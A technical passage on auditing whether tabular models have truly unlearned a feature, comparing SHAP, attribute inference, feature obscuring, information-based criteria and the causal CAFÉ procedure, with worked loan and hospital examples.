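In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra illustrate all three problems with two real datasets, on income and drug consumption, and a semi-synthetic one on heart disease. They targeted either sensitive attributes, such as gender and age, or plausible causes of the outcome, such as smoking and body-mass index (BMI). They simulated unlearning by retraining the model without the target's column.

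One study tested its own method, causal fuzzing, against permutation importance, SHAP and fairness metrics, which compare predictions between groups. Causal fuzzing changes the target, updates the variables downstream of it and averages the absolute change in the prediction. It can also hold some of those variables fixed to isolate a causal pathway.

Causal fuzzing needs a causal graph. For heart disease, Mazhar and Galhotra used the known structure behind the data, and for income they drew a coarse graph from domain knowledge. For drug consumption, they started with LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers the direction of the arrows from the data, and kept only the arrows they found plausible. They describe the graphs as coarse hypotheses for choosing tests and do not claim the graphs show the true causal structure.

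The heart-disease model without smoking had the same problem as the loan model. SHAP and permutation importance suggested that smoking had negligible influence, while causal fuzzing found substantial influence through blood pressure and BMI.

In the drug-consumption data, education appeared to have little overall influence because two channels nearly cancelled out. One lowered the predicted risk through health awareness and conscientiousness, and the other raised it through social exposure and extraversion.

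In two cases, the overall result masked a stronger influence within a subgroup. Age had only a moderate influence on predicted income overall but was a dominant factor among people under 40. After BMI was removed from the heart-disease model, it still influenced predictions indirectly through blood pressure, and this influence was much stronger for older people.

These cases show how the failures can arise in models trained on more realistic data than a toy formula, but they are a weak basis for comparing the methods. The results are mostly qualitative, and only the two heart-disease cases are explicitly audits of a model after unlearning. The attribution result for smoking was also guaranteed, because a column the model no longer receives can't have a direct effect. SHAP produces a value for every person, so an auditor could have averaged the values over people under 40 just as easily as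 over everyone.

The cancellation depends heavily on the graph's assumption that education changes people's conscientiousness and extraversion. One could equally argue that conscientious people stay in education longer. If conscientiousness affects education and not the reverse, it is a proxy for education but not a descendant, and education no longer lowers risk through it. Removing a column is the simplest form of unlearning, and Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that it does not capture more realistic methods. Their later work, *CAFÉ*, tests several such methods against known effects and measures how often the attribution checks fail.

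### When the scores are still useful

In defence of attribution, every score in the loan example was correct. The model does not read location, and it adds 0.20 for 20 km of commuting. The mistake was to conclude that location has no influence because the model does not read it. An auditor who already suspects commute distance can look up its score and see that it matters. If the old model is available, the auditor can also check whether commute distance gained weight when location was removed, as it did in the previous section's example.

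Attribution is also good at detecting when a model still uses a column it was trained to ignore, which matters because many unlearning methods leave the column in place. If changing the location field alone still changes a prediction, the model still uses location, and the auditor can prove this without a causal graph. Direct perturbation is therefore a sensible first check, especially since it needs only two predictions per applicant, far fewer than SHAP.

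SHAP needs some care even when the only question is which inputs a model reads. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, even though the function changes with that feature. Interventional SHAP combines feature values from different data points, so it evaluates the function at points off the ring. Someone who chooses the function's values at those points can make the contributions cancel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that used such points to make an unfair model look fair, so an auditor should take the example seriously when the provider has a reason to cheat.

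They also prove that checking SHAP values over a wider set of points repairs this problem. The set contains every combination of feature values in which each value, taken separately, occurs in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero at all these points if and only if the function does not depend on the feature there. In practice, the auditor shuffles every column independently, computes the SHAP values and averages their absolute values. A small average then implies that the feature has little effect on the function, even if KernelSHAP, the usual algorithm, approximates the true SHAP values badly.

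The repaired test is strict. Shuffling creates impossible applicants, such as someone who lives next door to work and commutes 40 km, and a model may fail only because of how it treats them. A pass is good evidence that the model ignores the column, but the loan model would also pass this test for location.

If a model adds up its terms, an auditor could recover the total effect from SHAP by adding the changes in the SHAP values of all of location's descendants. In the first version of the loan model, that is 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. But to get the 20 km, the auditor has to know how much commute distance changes with location, which no attribution score contains. An auditor can supply that knowledge by hand for two or three suspicious inputs, but with several hundred they first need a way to find the proxies.

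## Measuring information that proxies carry

To find the proxies among several hundred inputs, an auditor can try to predict the target from each one, for example location from commute distance. The auditor can also try to predict location from the model's answers, to see whether they contain information about it. These tests require the target's true value for a sample of people, but no causal graph.

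### Guessing the target from a model's answers

The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

gap = |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)|,

where Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no prediction and Z is the target. If a lender refuses 50% of applicants from B and 30% of applicants from A, the gap is 0.20.

An attribute inference attack guesses an attribute Z from a model's predictions. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) consider an attacker who can only query the model but knows Z for a sample of people. The attacker trains a second model on part of this sample to guess Z from the predictions, and tests it on the rest. The measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups, so always guessing the larger group scores 50%, however large that group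 is.

An attack on yes-or-no predictions needs hardly any training. The attacker guesses "B" for everyone the lender refuses and "A" for everyone else. These guesses are right for 50% of B's applicants and 70% of A's, a balanced accuracy of 60%. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the best possible attack on such predictions scores ½ × (1 + gap), so here the two tests measure the same thing.

Scores can reveal more than decisions. Suppose half of A's applicants get a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, while everyone in B gets 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but the score always reveals the location. On US census data, Aalmoes and colleagues guessed people's sex with a balanced accuracy of 58% from yes-or-no income predictions and 68% from the scores, although the model did not have sex as an input. An older attack with a fixed cut-off reached only 56% on the same scores. For race, the older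 attack reached 50%, which is chance, and the newer one reached 61%. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the attacker was weak. *Dikaios* (2022) offers this kind of attack to model builders as an auditing tool.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead train a probe, a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the target from embeddings. An embedding is a list of a network's activations for one input. Suppose each X-ray's embedding is a pair (u, v), and the network's answer is u. If v is 1 for every image from hospital X and 0 for every image from hospital Y, a probe can identify the hospital perfectly, even if the answers contain no information about the hospital.

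A successful probe doesn't show that the model learned the target from the data in question. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), linear probes could identify a forgotten class after unlearning, but they could also identify it in a model retrained without that class. Features that a network learns from other classes are often good enough to recognize a new one.

### Obscuring a feature

These tests detect information about the target but do not measure how much the model relies on it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit that measures this reliance using only the model's answers. Its motivating example is redlining, where a lender leaves out race but uses zip codes, which carry much the same information in a segregated city.

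They took their principle from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*: one can estimate how much information a feature carries by trying to predict it from the other features. If nobody can predict it, no proxy for it remains. Both papers measure the quality of a prediction by the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the error rates in each group:

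BER = ½ × [Pr(guess 1 | Z = 0) + Pr(guess 0 | Z = 1)].

This is one minus the balanced accuracy, so 0.5 is chance when there are two groups.

Feldman and colleagues used the balanced error rate (BER) to certify whole datasets. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, there is disparate impact if a minority's selection rate is at most 80% of the majority's. An employer that selects 40% of the minority breaks this rule if it selects at least 50% of the majority. The gap is then at least 0.10, and anyone can guess people's group from the decisions with a BER of at most 0.45. So if no predictor using all the inputs achieves a BER of 0.45 or lower, no model that uses those inputs and selects 40% of the minority can break the rule. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the result to thresholds other than 80%. However, an auditor can try only some predictors, so they can't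 be sure that none would reach 0.45.

Adler and colleagues call a dataset ε-obscure with respect to a feature if every function that predicts the feature from the remaining columns has a BER above ε. The feature's influence on a model is the accuracy that the model loses on the obscured data:

influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the obscured data.

The auditor does not retrain the model, only feeds it altered inputs.

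To obscure location, the auditor has to change the other columns until they can't be used to predict it. For example, suppose three applicants from A commute 8, 10 and 12 km, and three from B commute 28, 30 and 32 km. The auditor ranks the commutes within each group and replaces each one with the median of the values at that rank across the groups, which for two groups is the midpoint. The shortest commutes, 8 and 28, both become 18, and the others become 20 and 22. Both groups now have the same distribution, so commute distance can't be used to predict location. The applicants in each group keep their order, and no other common distribution would require less total movement.

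Suppose a model predicts default for everyone who commutes more than 25 km, and two of the three applicants from B default and none from A do. The model is right about five of the six applicants. On the obscured data it predicts no defaults and is right about four, so location's influence is 5/6 − 4/6, or about 0.17.

If the target is numeric, the auditor first sorts its values into bins. In other columns that hold categories, the auditor reassigns values until every group has the same proportion of each category. Adler and colleagues also obscure features gradually, in ten steps, and call the method gradient feature auditing.

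Like permutation importance, a score based on accuracy misses changes in predictions that leave accuracy the same. Adler and colleagues therefore propose a second version, consistency, which is better for unlearning because it measures the share of predictions that stay the same after obscuring.

### What the audit found

Adler and colleagues first tested the method on 6,000 rows in two classes. Three columns contained the row number i as i, 2i and −i. A fourth was random and a fifth constant. They trained a decision tree that read only the first column and was always right. The table compares the tree's accuracy after randomizing one column at a time, as an older audit does, with its accuracy after obscuring.

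| Column | Accuracy after randomizing | Accuracy after obscuring |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2i | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| −i | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Randomizing correctly shows that the tree uses only i. Obscuring shows that 2i and −i contain the same information as i, so removing either from the data means removing i as well. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, seems to have used all three columns. Randomizing any one of them left its accuracy at 87% or 88%, but obscuring any one reduced it to 50%.

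On the Adult census data, randomizing sex changed almost none of a decision tree's income predictions, but obscuring sex changed 13% of them and obscuring race changed 8%. Adult also records education twice, in words and as a number. Randomizing gave these two columns different consistency scores, 0.98 and 0.92, while obscuring gave both 0.65, as it should because each column is a perfect proxy for the other. Small differences call for caution, because obscuring even the random column in the first test lowered the tree's accuracy by four percentage points.

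A more serious limitation is that the method alters one column at a time, so, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot guarantee to remove all influence. Suppose two yes-or-no columns always agree for applicants from A and always disagree for applicants from B, and that each column is "yes" for half of the applicants in both places. The two columns together identify every applicant's location, but the procedure leaves both unchanged because neither carries any information about location by itself.

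### Separating the target from everything else

Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, replace the column-by-column changes with a learned representation. They train an encoder to compress a person's data into a code, a decoder to reconstruct the data from the code and the target, and a third network to predict the target from the code alone. They also train the encoder to make the third network's predictions fail. If this works, the code contains everything about the person except what the target reveals.

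The auditor can then change the target, let the decoder fill in the other features, and send the result to the model. In the example where the commute is C = L + u, L represents where an applicant lives and u where they work. An ideal code is u, and the decoder adds L to get the commute. If the model's score is 0.2 C, SHAP now attributes 0.2 L to location (taking the averages as zero), twice as much as observational SHAP did.

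Unlike the 2016 audit, this method gives a score for each person and works on continuous targets and images. One of its error measures, the disentanglement error, is the third network's mean squared error divided by the target's variance. A value of 1 means that the network does no better than always guessing the average. A lower value indicates that the code still contains information about the target, so the audit may underestimate the target's influence.

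The results depend heavily on the quality of the representation. Marx and colleagues audited a model that computes x + y, on data that also contained 2x, x², 2y and y². With a perfect hand-made representation, the proxies for x and y all got the same influence scores as x and y. With a learned one, the scores were noisier. For a model that had to recognize hearts in images of simple shapes, the audit correctly ranked shape first but gave it only small scores, and two of the three error measures were high. On the Adult dataset, the audit found substantially more influence of sex than SHAP did on the original columns.

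### Independence as a training objective

If an auditor can measure how much the predictions reveal about the target, a developer can train the model to reveal less. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, define feature unlearning in this way. A model has unlearned Z if its output Ŷ is statistically independent of Z, or equivalently if their mutual information I(Ŷ; Z) is zero. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about Z that comes from seeing Ŷ. The training objective is to minimize

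(1 − λ) × (loss on the task) + λ × I(Ŷ; Z),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for independence.

A small value of I limits every attacker, including those an auditor hasn't tested. For two equally large groups, if I is at most 0.1 bits, nobody can guess the group from the output with more than about 68% accuracy. At 0.01 bits, the limit is about 56%. Further processing of the output cannot raise I. To use these limits, however, an auditor has to estimate I from a finite sample.

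For certain measures of usefulness, Xu and Strohmer also derive the best solution when independence must be exact. It moves each group's data to a common distribution "between" the groups. For one numerical feature and two equally large groups, this is the same midpoint shift as in the 2016 audit. But the solution moves all features jointly, so it also covers information that appears only in combinations of features. However, the common distribution is hard to compute.

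On four datasets, including Adult, the trained models had the best balance between accuracy and parity gap on two and came a close second on the other two. Xu and Strohmer computed the gap from average scores, which can be equal across groups even when individual scores reveal the group, as in the example with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. A strong attribute inference attack would have been a harder test.

A model may also have to use the target to hide it, and the models in this experiment received it as an input. For example, a lender could make scores independent of location by subtracting the average commute at an applicant's address from the applicant's own commute. This would protect the applicant's privacy, but it would break a promise not to use location.

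### When the target and the proxy share a cause

All of these methods measure association, and two things can be associated because both depend on a third. Suppose patients have their X-rays taken at a regional imaging centre and then go to one of two hospitals, X or Y. The northern centre has a type 1 scanner and the southern centre a type 2. Both regions have the same number of patients. In the north 90% choose hospital X, and in the south 10% do. A model that no longer receives the hospital's name computes

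score = 0.3 + 0.2 × (1 if the scanner is type 1, otherwise 0)

and flags everyone with a score above 0.4.

The model flags 90% of X's patients and 10% of Y's, so the parity gap is 0.80. An attacker who guesses "X" for every flagged patient is right 90% of the time, so by the information criterion the model has clearly not unlearned the hospital. But if a patient from the north goes to Y instead of X, the X-ray and the score stay the same, which means the hospital has no influence by the causal criterion.

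The same numbers could also arise without imaging centres, if each hospital took its own X-rays and used a type 1 scanner for nine in ten patients at X and one in ten at Y. In that case, sending a patient from Y to X would raise the chance of a type 1 scanner from 10% to 90% and the average score by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The parity gap and the attack's accuracy would be the same as before, because the joint data on hospitals, scanners and scores are the same. The disentangled audit cannot distinguish the two cases either. Although it changes the hospital and lets the scanner respond, as an intervention would, its decoder learned that response from the same data. If the records include the region, comparing patients within each region helps, but an auditor still needs a reason to think that region affects the choice of scanner.

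Mazhar and Galhotra ran a similar comparison with 2,000 real chest X-rays, which they altered to look as if they came from either hospital's scanner. When the hospital determined the scanner style, the hospital's true effect on the predictions after its name was removed was 0.037, and the parity gap was 0.279. When the hospital and scanner style depended only on a common cause, the true effect was zero, but the gap was still 0.139. In this second case, a probe on the embeddings also detected the hospital, and would correctly rank a pair of images, one from each hospital, 72% of the time.

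Mazhar and Galhotra point out that the gap of 0.279 is 7.5 times the true effect. This ratio overstates the problem, because the gap is computed from yes-or-no decisions, while the effect is a change in probability. In the example above, a change of only 0.16 in the average score goes with a gap of 0.80. The gap of 0.139 where nothing should remain is stronger evidence against these tests, which also raised false alarms in other experiments on models with no residual influence.

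An information test can also pass when a causal effect remains. Suppose moving from A to B adds 0.20 to an applicant's score through the commute, but B's residents earn more, which lowers their scores by 0.20. The scores at A and B can then have the same distribution, in which case every information test passes. But each applicant who moves from A to B on the same income still scores 0.20 higher.

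### Which criterion a request calls for

A ban on proxies calls for the information criterion. Feldman and colleagues base their criterion on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose hiring criteria, such as high-school diplomas, largely correlated with race. The effect on the groups mattered, not whether the employer used race itself. A ban on redlining would be of little use if a lender could defend using zip codes by arguing that race and address both stem from family wealth. The criterion is strict, though, because it also forbids proxies with a legitimate use. Feldman and colleagues note that disparate impact is not illegal by itself and that an employer can plead business necessity. Complying can also reduce accuracy, which fell by 15% on the census data and 5% on a medical dataset when Aalmoes and colleagues enforced parity.

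Privacy also calls for the information criterion. If a patient does not want an insurer to learn which hospital treated them, it makes no difference whether the model reveals it through a cause or a correlation. But the auditor needs to compare what an attacker learns with what they could have learned without the model. Aalmoes and colleagues count an attack as a privacy risk only if the attacker learns something more. In the example with imaging centres, anyone who knows that a patient lives in the north can already guess the hospital with 90% accuracy, and the model's answer adds nothing.

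A promise not to use an attribute should be tested with the causal criterion. If a clinic promises that the choice of hospital will not affect a patient's result, that promise holds for the model with regional imaging centres. Failing this model would push the developer to remove information about the scanner, which the model may need to read the image correctly.

The main objection to the causal criterion is that someone has to draw the graph. Mazhar and Galhotra reply that no test can separate influence from association without causal assumptions, and that drawing a graph at least makes them explicit, so others can dispute them. This reply is convincing for a promise of non-use, but it doesn't count against a privacy test, which isn't meant to separate the two. A provider who draws the graph can also pass by leaving out the arrow from hospital to scanner. Information tests are therefore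 useful even when the criterion is causal, because they give the auditor a list of inputs that predict the target. The provider should have to justify every missing arrow from the target to an input on that list.

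## Intervening on a feature and its consequences

To find out how an applicant's score would change if the applicant moved, an auditor needs more than the fact that commute distance predicts location. The auditor has to set the location to a new value, work out how the commute would change, and query the model again. Mazhar and Galhotra designed CAFÉ to do this for any feature in tabular data, using only the model's predictions.

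### The procedure

The auditor needs a causal graph of the features and a sample of people for whom the target's value is known. The auditor also chooses a contrast, which is a pair of target values to compare, such as locations A and B. A yes-or-no target has only one possible contrast. For a numeric target, two common but clearly different values are a sensible choice. The test then has five steps:

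1. Find the target's descendants in the graph and sort them so that each comes after its causes.
2. For each descendant, fit a mechanism, which is a small regression model that predicts the descendant from its direct causes.
3. For each person, compute the residual, which is the descendant's actual value minus the mechanism's prediction.
4. Set the target to A and recompute the descendants in causal order, each as the mechanism's new prediction plus the person's own residual. Do the same for B, and leave all other inputs as they are.
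5. Send both versions of the person to the model and compare the predictions.

The order of computation matters when one descendant depends on another. If location changes the commute and the commute changes fuel costs, the auditor needs to compute the new commute before the new fuel costs.

Let Dᵢ(A) be the values that person i's descendants take when the target is A, let Wᵢ be the person's other inputs, and let M be the model. The total, direct and channel probes are

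total effect = M(B, Dᵢ(B), Wᵢ) − M(A, Dᵢ(A), Wᵢ),

direct effect = M(B, Dᵢ(A), Wᵢ) − M(A, Dᵢ(A), Wᵢ),

channel effect = M(A, Dᵢᶜ(B), Wᵢ) − M(A, Dᵢ(A), Wᵢ).

In the last line, Dᵢᶜ(B) means that only the descendants on channel c take their values for B. The residual influence is the average size of the total effect over the n people tested:

residual influence = (1/n) × Σᵢ |total effect for person i|.

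The auditor can average the direct and channel effects in the same way.

In the loan example, suppose an applicant lives at A and commutes 15 km. The mechanism predicts 12 km for people at A and 32 km for people at B. The applicant's residual is therefore 3 km, perhaps because their office is on the edge of town. The auditor keeps these 3 km, so the commute from B becomes 35 km.

| Query | Location | Commute | Score | Change |
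|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A | 15 km | 0.15 + r | – |
| Total probe | B | 35 km | 0.35 + r | 0.20 |
| Direct probe | B | 15 km | 0.15 + r | 0 |
| Commute channel | A | 35 km | 0.35 + r | 0.20 |

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains why such measurements are much harder in medicine. To separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin use, for example, a researcher would have to observe the same patients with and without the drug. But an auditor can query a model about the same applicant as often as the budget allows, and has to estimate only the applicant's commute from B.

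### Why the applicant keeps the residual

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the three stages of this reasoning abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the unobserved circumstances that fit what happened to this person, action changes the target, and prediction computes the consequences under the same circumstances. The result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to one particular person. If the mechanism is an estimate plus an unexplained term, abduction only requires subtracting the estimate from the observed value, as in the worked example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020).

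An auditor who uses the mechanism's predictions without the residuals can miss influence. The omission is harmless in the linear loan model, since 32 − 12 is also 20 km. But suppose the model instead adds 0.20 to the score of anyone who commutes more than 34 km. If the auditor uses only the predictions, everybody at B commutes 32 km, so nobody crosses the threshold and the auditor finds no influence. Adding the residuals back puts the applicant above at 35 km, and that applicant gets the extra 0.20. If a quarter of applicants have residuals above 2 km, the residual influence is 0.05.

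Dropping the residual from only one side of the comparison is worse. The auditor would then compare the actual 15 km at A with the predicted 32 km at B, and would get 0.17 even in the linear model. The same mistake would make the score fall by 0.03 even if the applicant stayed at A, because the commute would drop from 15 to 12 km.

### Descendants that are categories

A categorical descendant such as car ownership has no meaningful residual, so CAFÉ draws its category from the mechanism's fitted probabilities. The result then depends on how the draws for A and B are linked.

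Suppose 30% of people at location A and 70% at location B own a car, and the model adds 0.10 to the score of car owners. An auditor can give each person one random number between 0 and 1 and use it for both locations, so that the person owns a car at A if the number is below 0.3 and at B if it is below 0.7. Ownership then changes for 40% of people, and the residual influence is 0.040. If the auditor instead draws a separate number for each location, ownership changes for 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of people, and the residual influence is 0.058. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model would pass the first audit and fail the second.

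Separate draws can even produce an influence where none exists. If half the people own a car at both locations and the other half own one at neither, moving never changes ownership. Separate draws still change it for half of all the people, which gives an influence of 0.05.

With only two categories, it is usually reasonable to assume that moving to B makes some people buy a car and nobody sell one. This is the monotonicity assumption, and it leads to the shared random number. With more categories, sharing a number is not enough. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four categories, which here can be ways of getting to work:

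| | Bicycle | Bus | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| At B | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If the auditor lines up the categories in this order, a bus passenger at A has a number between 0.25 and 0.50. At B, that range corresponds to the train, or to the car if car comes before train. Both orders fit the data perfectly. The first order is odd because it moves people from the bus to the train, even though the bus is as popular at B as at A and the train is less popular.

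Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules out such switches, and a method that satisfies it. The method scores each category by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the category's probability, then selects the category with the highest score. The auditor draws random numbers that are consistent with the person's actual category and reuses them for the other location.

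This method treats categories as unordered, which suits modes of travel but not credit grades. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, recommend choosing the link by the type of variable, with a shared threshold for ordered categories. In their tests, the wrong link made counterfactual errors three to nine times larger, even when the models fitted the data equally well, and more data did not help.

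The choice matters for CAFÉ because CAFÉ averages absolute values. The average signed change in car ownership is +40 percentage points whichever way the values are drawn, since 30% of people own a car at A and 70% at B. The average absolute change depends on which people change, and that can't be determined from data on separate groups at A and B.

### The tolerance and the verdict

The auditor compares the residual influence with a tolerance δ, in the same units as the model's predictions. This δ is unrelated to the δ of a certificate. A tolerance of 0.05 on a predicted probability of default allows an average change of up to five percentage points. Statistical methods can't determine whether that is acceptable. If δ is zero, a large enough audit will fail any model that responds to the feature at all.

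Because the auditor tests only a sample of people, the measured influence may be above δ by chance. CAFÉ uses a bootstrap to allow for this. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the people tested, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these averages form an interval.

Suppose the average over 400 applicants is 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.048 to 0.072. With δ = 0.05, an auditor who fails a model only if the whole interval lies above δ would not fail this one. With 1,600 applicants and the same average, the interval would shrink to about 0.054 to 0.066, and the model would fail. Under this rule, an inconclusive result favors the provider. A regulator who wants proof of success should instead require the whole interval to lie below δ, and then neither audit would approve the model.

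The interval covers only the uncertainty that the auditor resamples. If the auditor keeps the same mechanisms in every round, the interval leaves out the error in estimating them, and it never covers errors in the graph.

A deterministic model that doesn't use the target or any descendant declared in the graph can't fail the test by accident. The two versions of a person differ only in inputs the model doesn't use, so its predictions for them are identical, even if the mechanisms are badly wrong. Every difference and every bootstrap average is therefore zero, and the interval can't lie above δ. The guarantee doesn't hold if the interface adds noise to its answers, because the absolute differences created by noise don't average to zero.

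The guarantee doesn't cover every model without a causal effect. If the graph wrongly includes an arrow from location to income, the mechanism may predict lower incomes at B. The auditor will then lower the applicant's income when moving them to B, and may fail a model that uses only income.

A model can also pass a test of the total effect while still using the target. In the example from the previous section, a lender subtracts the typical commute at an applicant's address from the actual commute. For the applicant above, the difference is 3 km at both A and B, so the total effect is zero. The direct probe gives −0.20 and the commute channel gives +0.20, which cancel out. If the lender promised not to use location, the auditor also needs to check the direct effect.

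### Why the parts need not add up to the whole

It is tempting to treat the direct and channel effects as shares of the total effect, but they often don't add up to it.

Suppose unlearning left the location column in place, and the model adds 0.01 to the score per km of commute at A and 0.02 per km at B. Moving the applicant from A to B lengthens the commute from 15 km to 35 km and raises the score from 0.15 to 0.70, a total effect of 0.55 (leaving out r). The direct effect, with the commute fixed at 15 km, is 0.15. The indirect effect, with the location fixed at A, is 0.20. The remaining 0.20 arises only when both change, because each of the extra 20 km then adds 0.02 instead of 0.01.

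Pearl proves that, even in such cases, the total effect equals the indirect effect of the move minus the direct effect of moving back. Moving back with the commute fixed at 35 km changes the score by −0.35, so the total effect is 0.20 − (−0.35) = 0.55. In a linear model, the direct effect of moving back is the direct effect of the move with the opposite sign, so the total effect is the sum of the move's direct and indirect effects.

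A single direct probe can therefore miss a direct effect. If a model uses location only when the commute is longer than 30 km, the probe at 15 km detects no effect, but one at 35 km does. Pearl's example is a drug that works only with aspirin, given to a patient who takes aspirin only when taking the drug. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, the drug seems to have no direct effect. An auditor can avoid this by running the direct probe from both A and B.

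The same problem arises between channels. Suppose a model adds 0.20 if the commute is longer than 30 km and there is no train station nearby. Moving from A to B lengthens the commute to 35 km and leaves no station nearby. Each channel effect is zero, because one change alone doesn't trigger the rule, but the total effect is 0.20. If the model used "or" instead of "and", each channel effect would be 0.20, and so would the total.

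Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, define the missing term as a separate interaction effect. For two channels, it is the effect of changing both minus the effects of changing each alone, so it is +0.20 for the "and" rule and −0.20 for the "or" rule. A developer can use this term to tell whether blocking either channel is enough, as under the "and" rule, or both must be blocked, as under the "or" rule.

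Channels that share a feature cause another mismatch. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the score per km of commuting and 0.001 per euro of monthly fuel costs, and each extra kilometre raises those costs by 5 euros. Moving to B adds 0.20 for the 20 km and 0.10 for the 100 euros of fuel, a total of 0.30. One channel runs from location through the commute to the score, and another runs from location through the commute and fuel costs to the score. If the probe for the second channel changes every feature on it, the measured effect is 0.30. Adding the first channel's 0.20 gives 0.50, because the commute's 0.20 is counted in both channels.

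Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect avoids this double counting. For the second channel, the auditor would compute fuel costs from the new commute but send the model the old commute. The effects would then be 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to the total effect. The drawback is that the model receives an applicant with a 15 km commute and the fuel costs of a 35 km one, a combination that may not appear in its training data.

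Even this definition doesn't give a unique answer when inputs interact. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, count 24 ways to divide a total effect exactly among four paths when there are two intermediate variables and the first affects the second. These differ in which paths they assign the interactions to. If every path effect starts from the same reference value, as CAFÉ's channel probes do when they start from A, the effects generally don't sum to the total. Averaging absolute values can also prevent them from summing to the total, because opposing effects no longer cancel. In the earlier example, where a move lengthens the commute but lowers the rent, the channel averages are 0.20 and 0.19 while the total is 0.01.

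Each channel effect is still a valid measure of what happens if only that channel's inputs change. But a developer can't conclude from a channel effect of 0.20 out of a total of 0.40 that removing the channel will halve the problem.

### The alternative of adjusting for common causes

An auditor can also estimate the total effect without creating any new versions of people. Backdoor adjustment, a standard method for observational data, compares people at A with people at B who are alike in the causes that location shares with the score. If w stands for these causes, the estimate is

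Σ_w Pr(w) × (E[score | B, w] − E[score | A, w]).

In the earlier example, family wealth affects both income and address. Suppose that half of all applicants are wealthy, including three quarters of the applicants at address A and one quarter of the applicants at address B.

| | Average score at A | Average score at B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Not wealthy | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 0.15 | 0.45 |

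The overall gap is 0.30, but within each wealth group it is 0.20, so the adjusted estimate is 0.20.

According to the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, the variables to adjust for must block every path that has an arrow pointing into the target, and must not include descendants of the target. Someone who also adjusts for commute distance compares only people with equal commutes and finds no effect of location, which is the same error as checking only the direct effect.

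With many variables, the auditor can't form a group for each combination of values. The usual solution, described in *G-computation and machine learning for estimating the causal effects*, is to fit a second model that predicts the outcome, here the lender's score, from location and the common causes. The auditor then uses this model to predict each person's score at A and at B, and averages the differences across people.

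Backdoor adjustment requires no mechanisms for descendants. The auditor needs the lender's model to score only real people, not impossible applicants. But the result is a population average, so opposite effects on different people can cancel out. CAFÉ's paired comparison detects such effects if the mechanisms capture them.

The two methods also give different results for a clean model, such as one that uses only income. Backdoor adjustment compares different people at A and B, whose incomes differ somewhat by chance even within a wealth group, so it will show a small effect of location in most samples. The paired comparison keeps income the same, so the effect is exactly zero.

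Both methods depend on the graph. Backdoor adjustment fails if the auditor overlooks a common cause of location and the score, and CAFÉ fails if the auditor overlooks a common cause of location and one of location's descendants.

### How the method changed between versions

In the first version of Mazhar and Galhotra's paper, posted in September 2025, "CAFÉ" was the name of an estimator based on backdoor adjustment. They presented it as a faster substitute for causal fuzzing, which sent changes through the graph one person at a time. In the October 2026 revision, CAFÉ is a paired procedure, and backdoor adjustment is one of the methods they compare it with.

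The first version defined the score as

ΔY = Σ_f Σ_z ( E[M(X) | z, f = θ_f] − E[M(X) | z, f = x_f] ),

where f runs over the target features, z over the values of the variables adjusted for, and θ_f and x_f are the new and old values of f. A model passed if ΔY stayed below a threshold.

This definition has several weaknesses. Positive and negative effects can cancel, both between people and between features. In the drug-consumption data, education lowered the predicted risk and ethnicity raised it, so their joint influence was close to zero. Mazhar and Galhotra presented this as a reason to look at each feature separately, but the model would still have passed under the joint score. Read literally, the definition also allows any large negative effect, since −0.50 is below every positive threshold. The sum over z also weights each group equally, whether it contains half the population or 1%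 of it.

The first version also computed the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. In the example with 0.01 per km at A and 0.02 at B, this gives 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, which attributes the whole interaction to the commute. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that such a difference has no meaningful causal interpretation when the target and the intermediate variable interact and the direct effect is computed by holding that variable at a set level.

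By April 2026, Mazhar and Galhotra's *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* averaged absolute changes in the prediction, so opposite changes for different people no longer cancel. The October revision keeps the absolute values. Two channels can still cancel for the same person, because the auditor takes the absolute value only after the model has combined them.

The other big change was to drop records and restrict the revision to features, which was the right decision. The first version treated a deleted record as a target made up of all of one person's features. The auditor would change these features and check whether the prediction changed. But a model that never saw the record will also give a different score if the person's income changes, so the test measures how the model uses income, not whether the record was in the training data.

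### What the auditor has to assume

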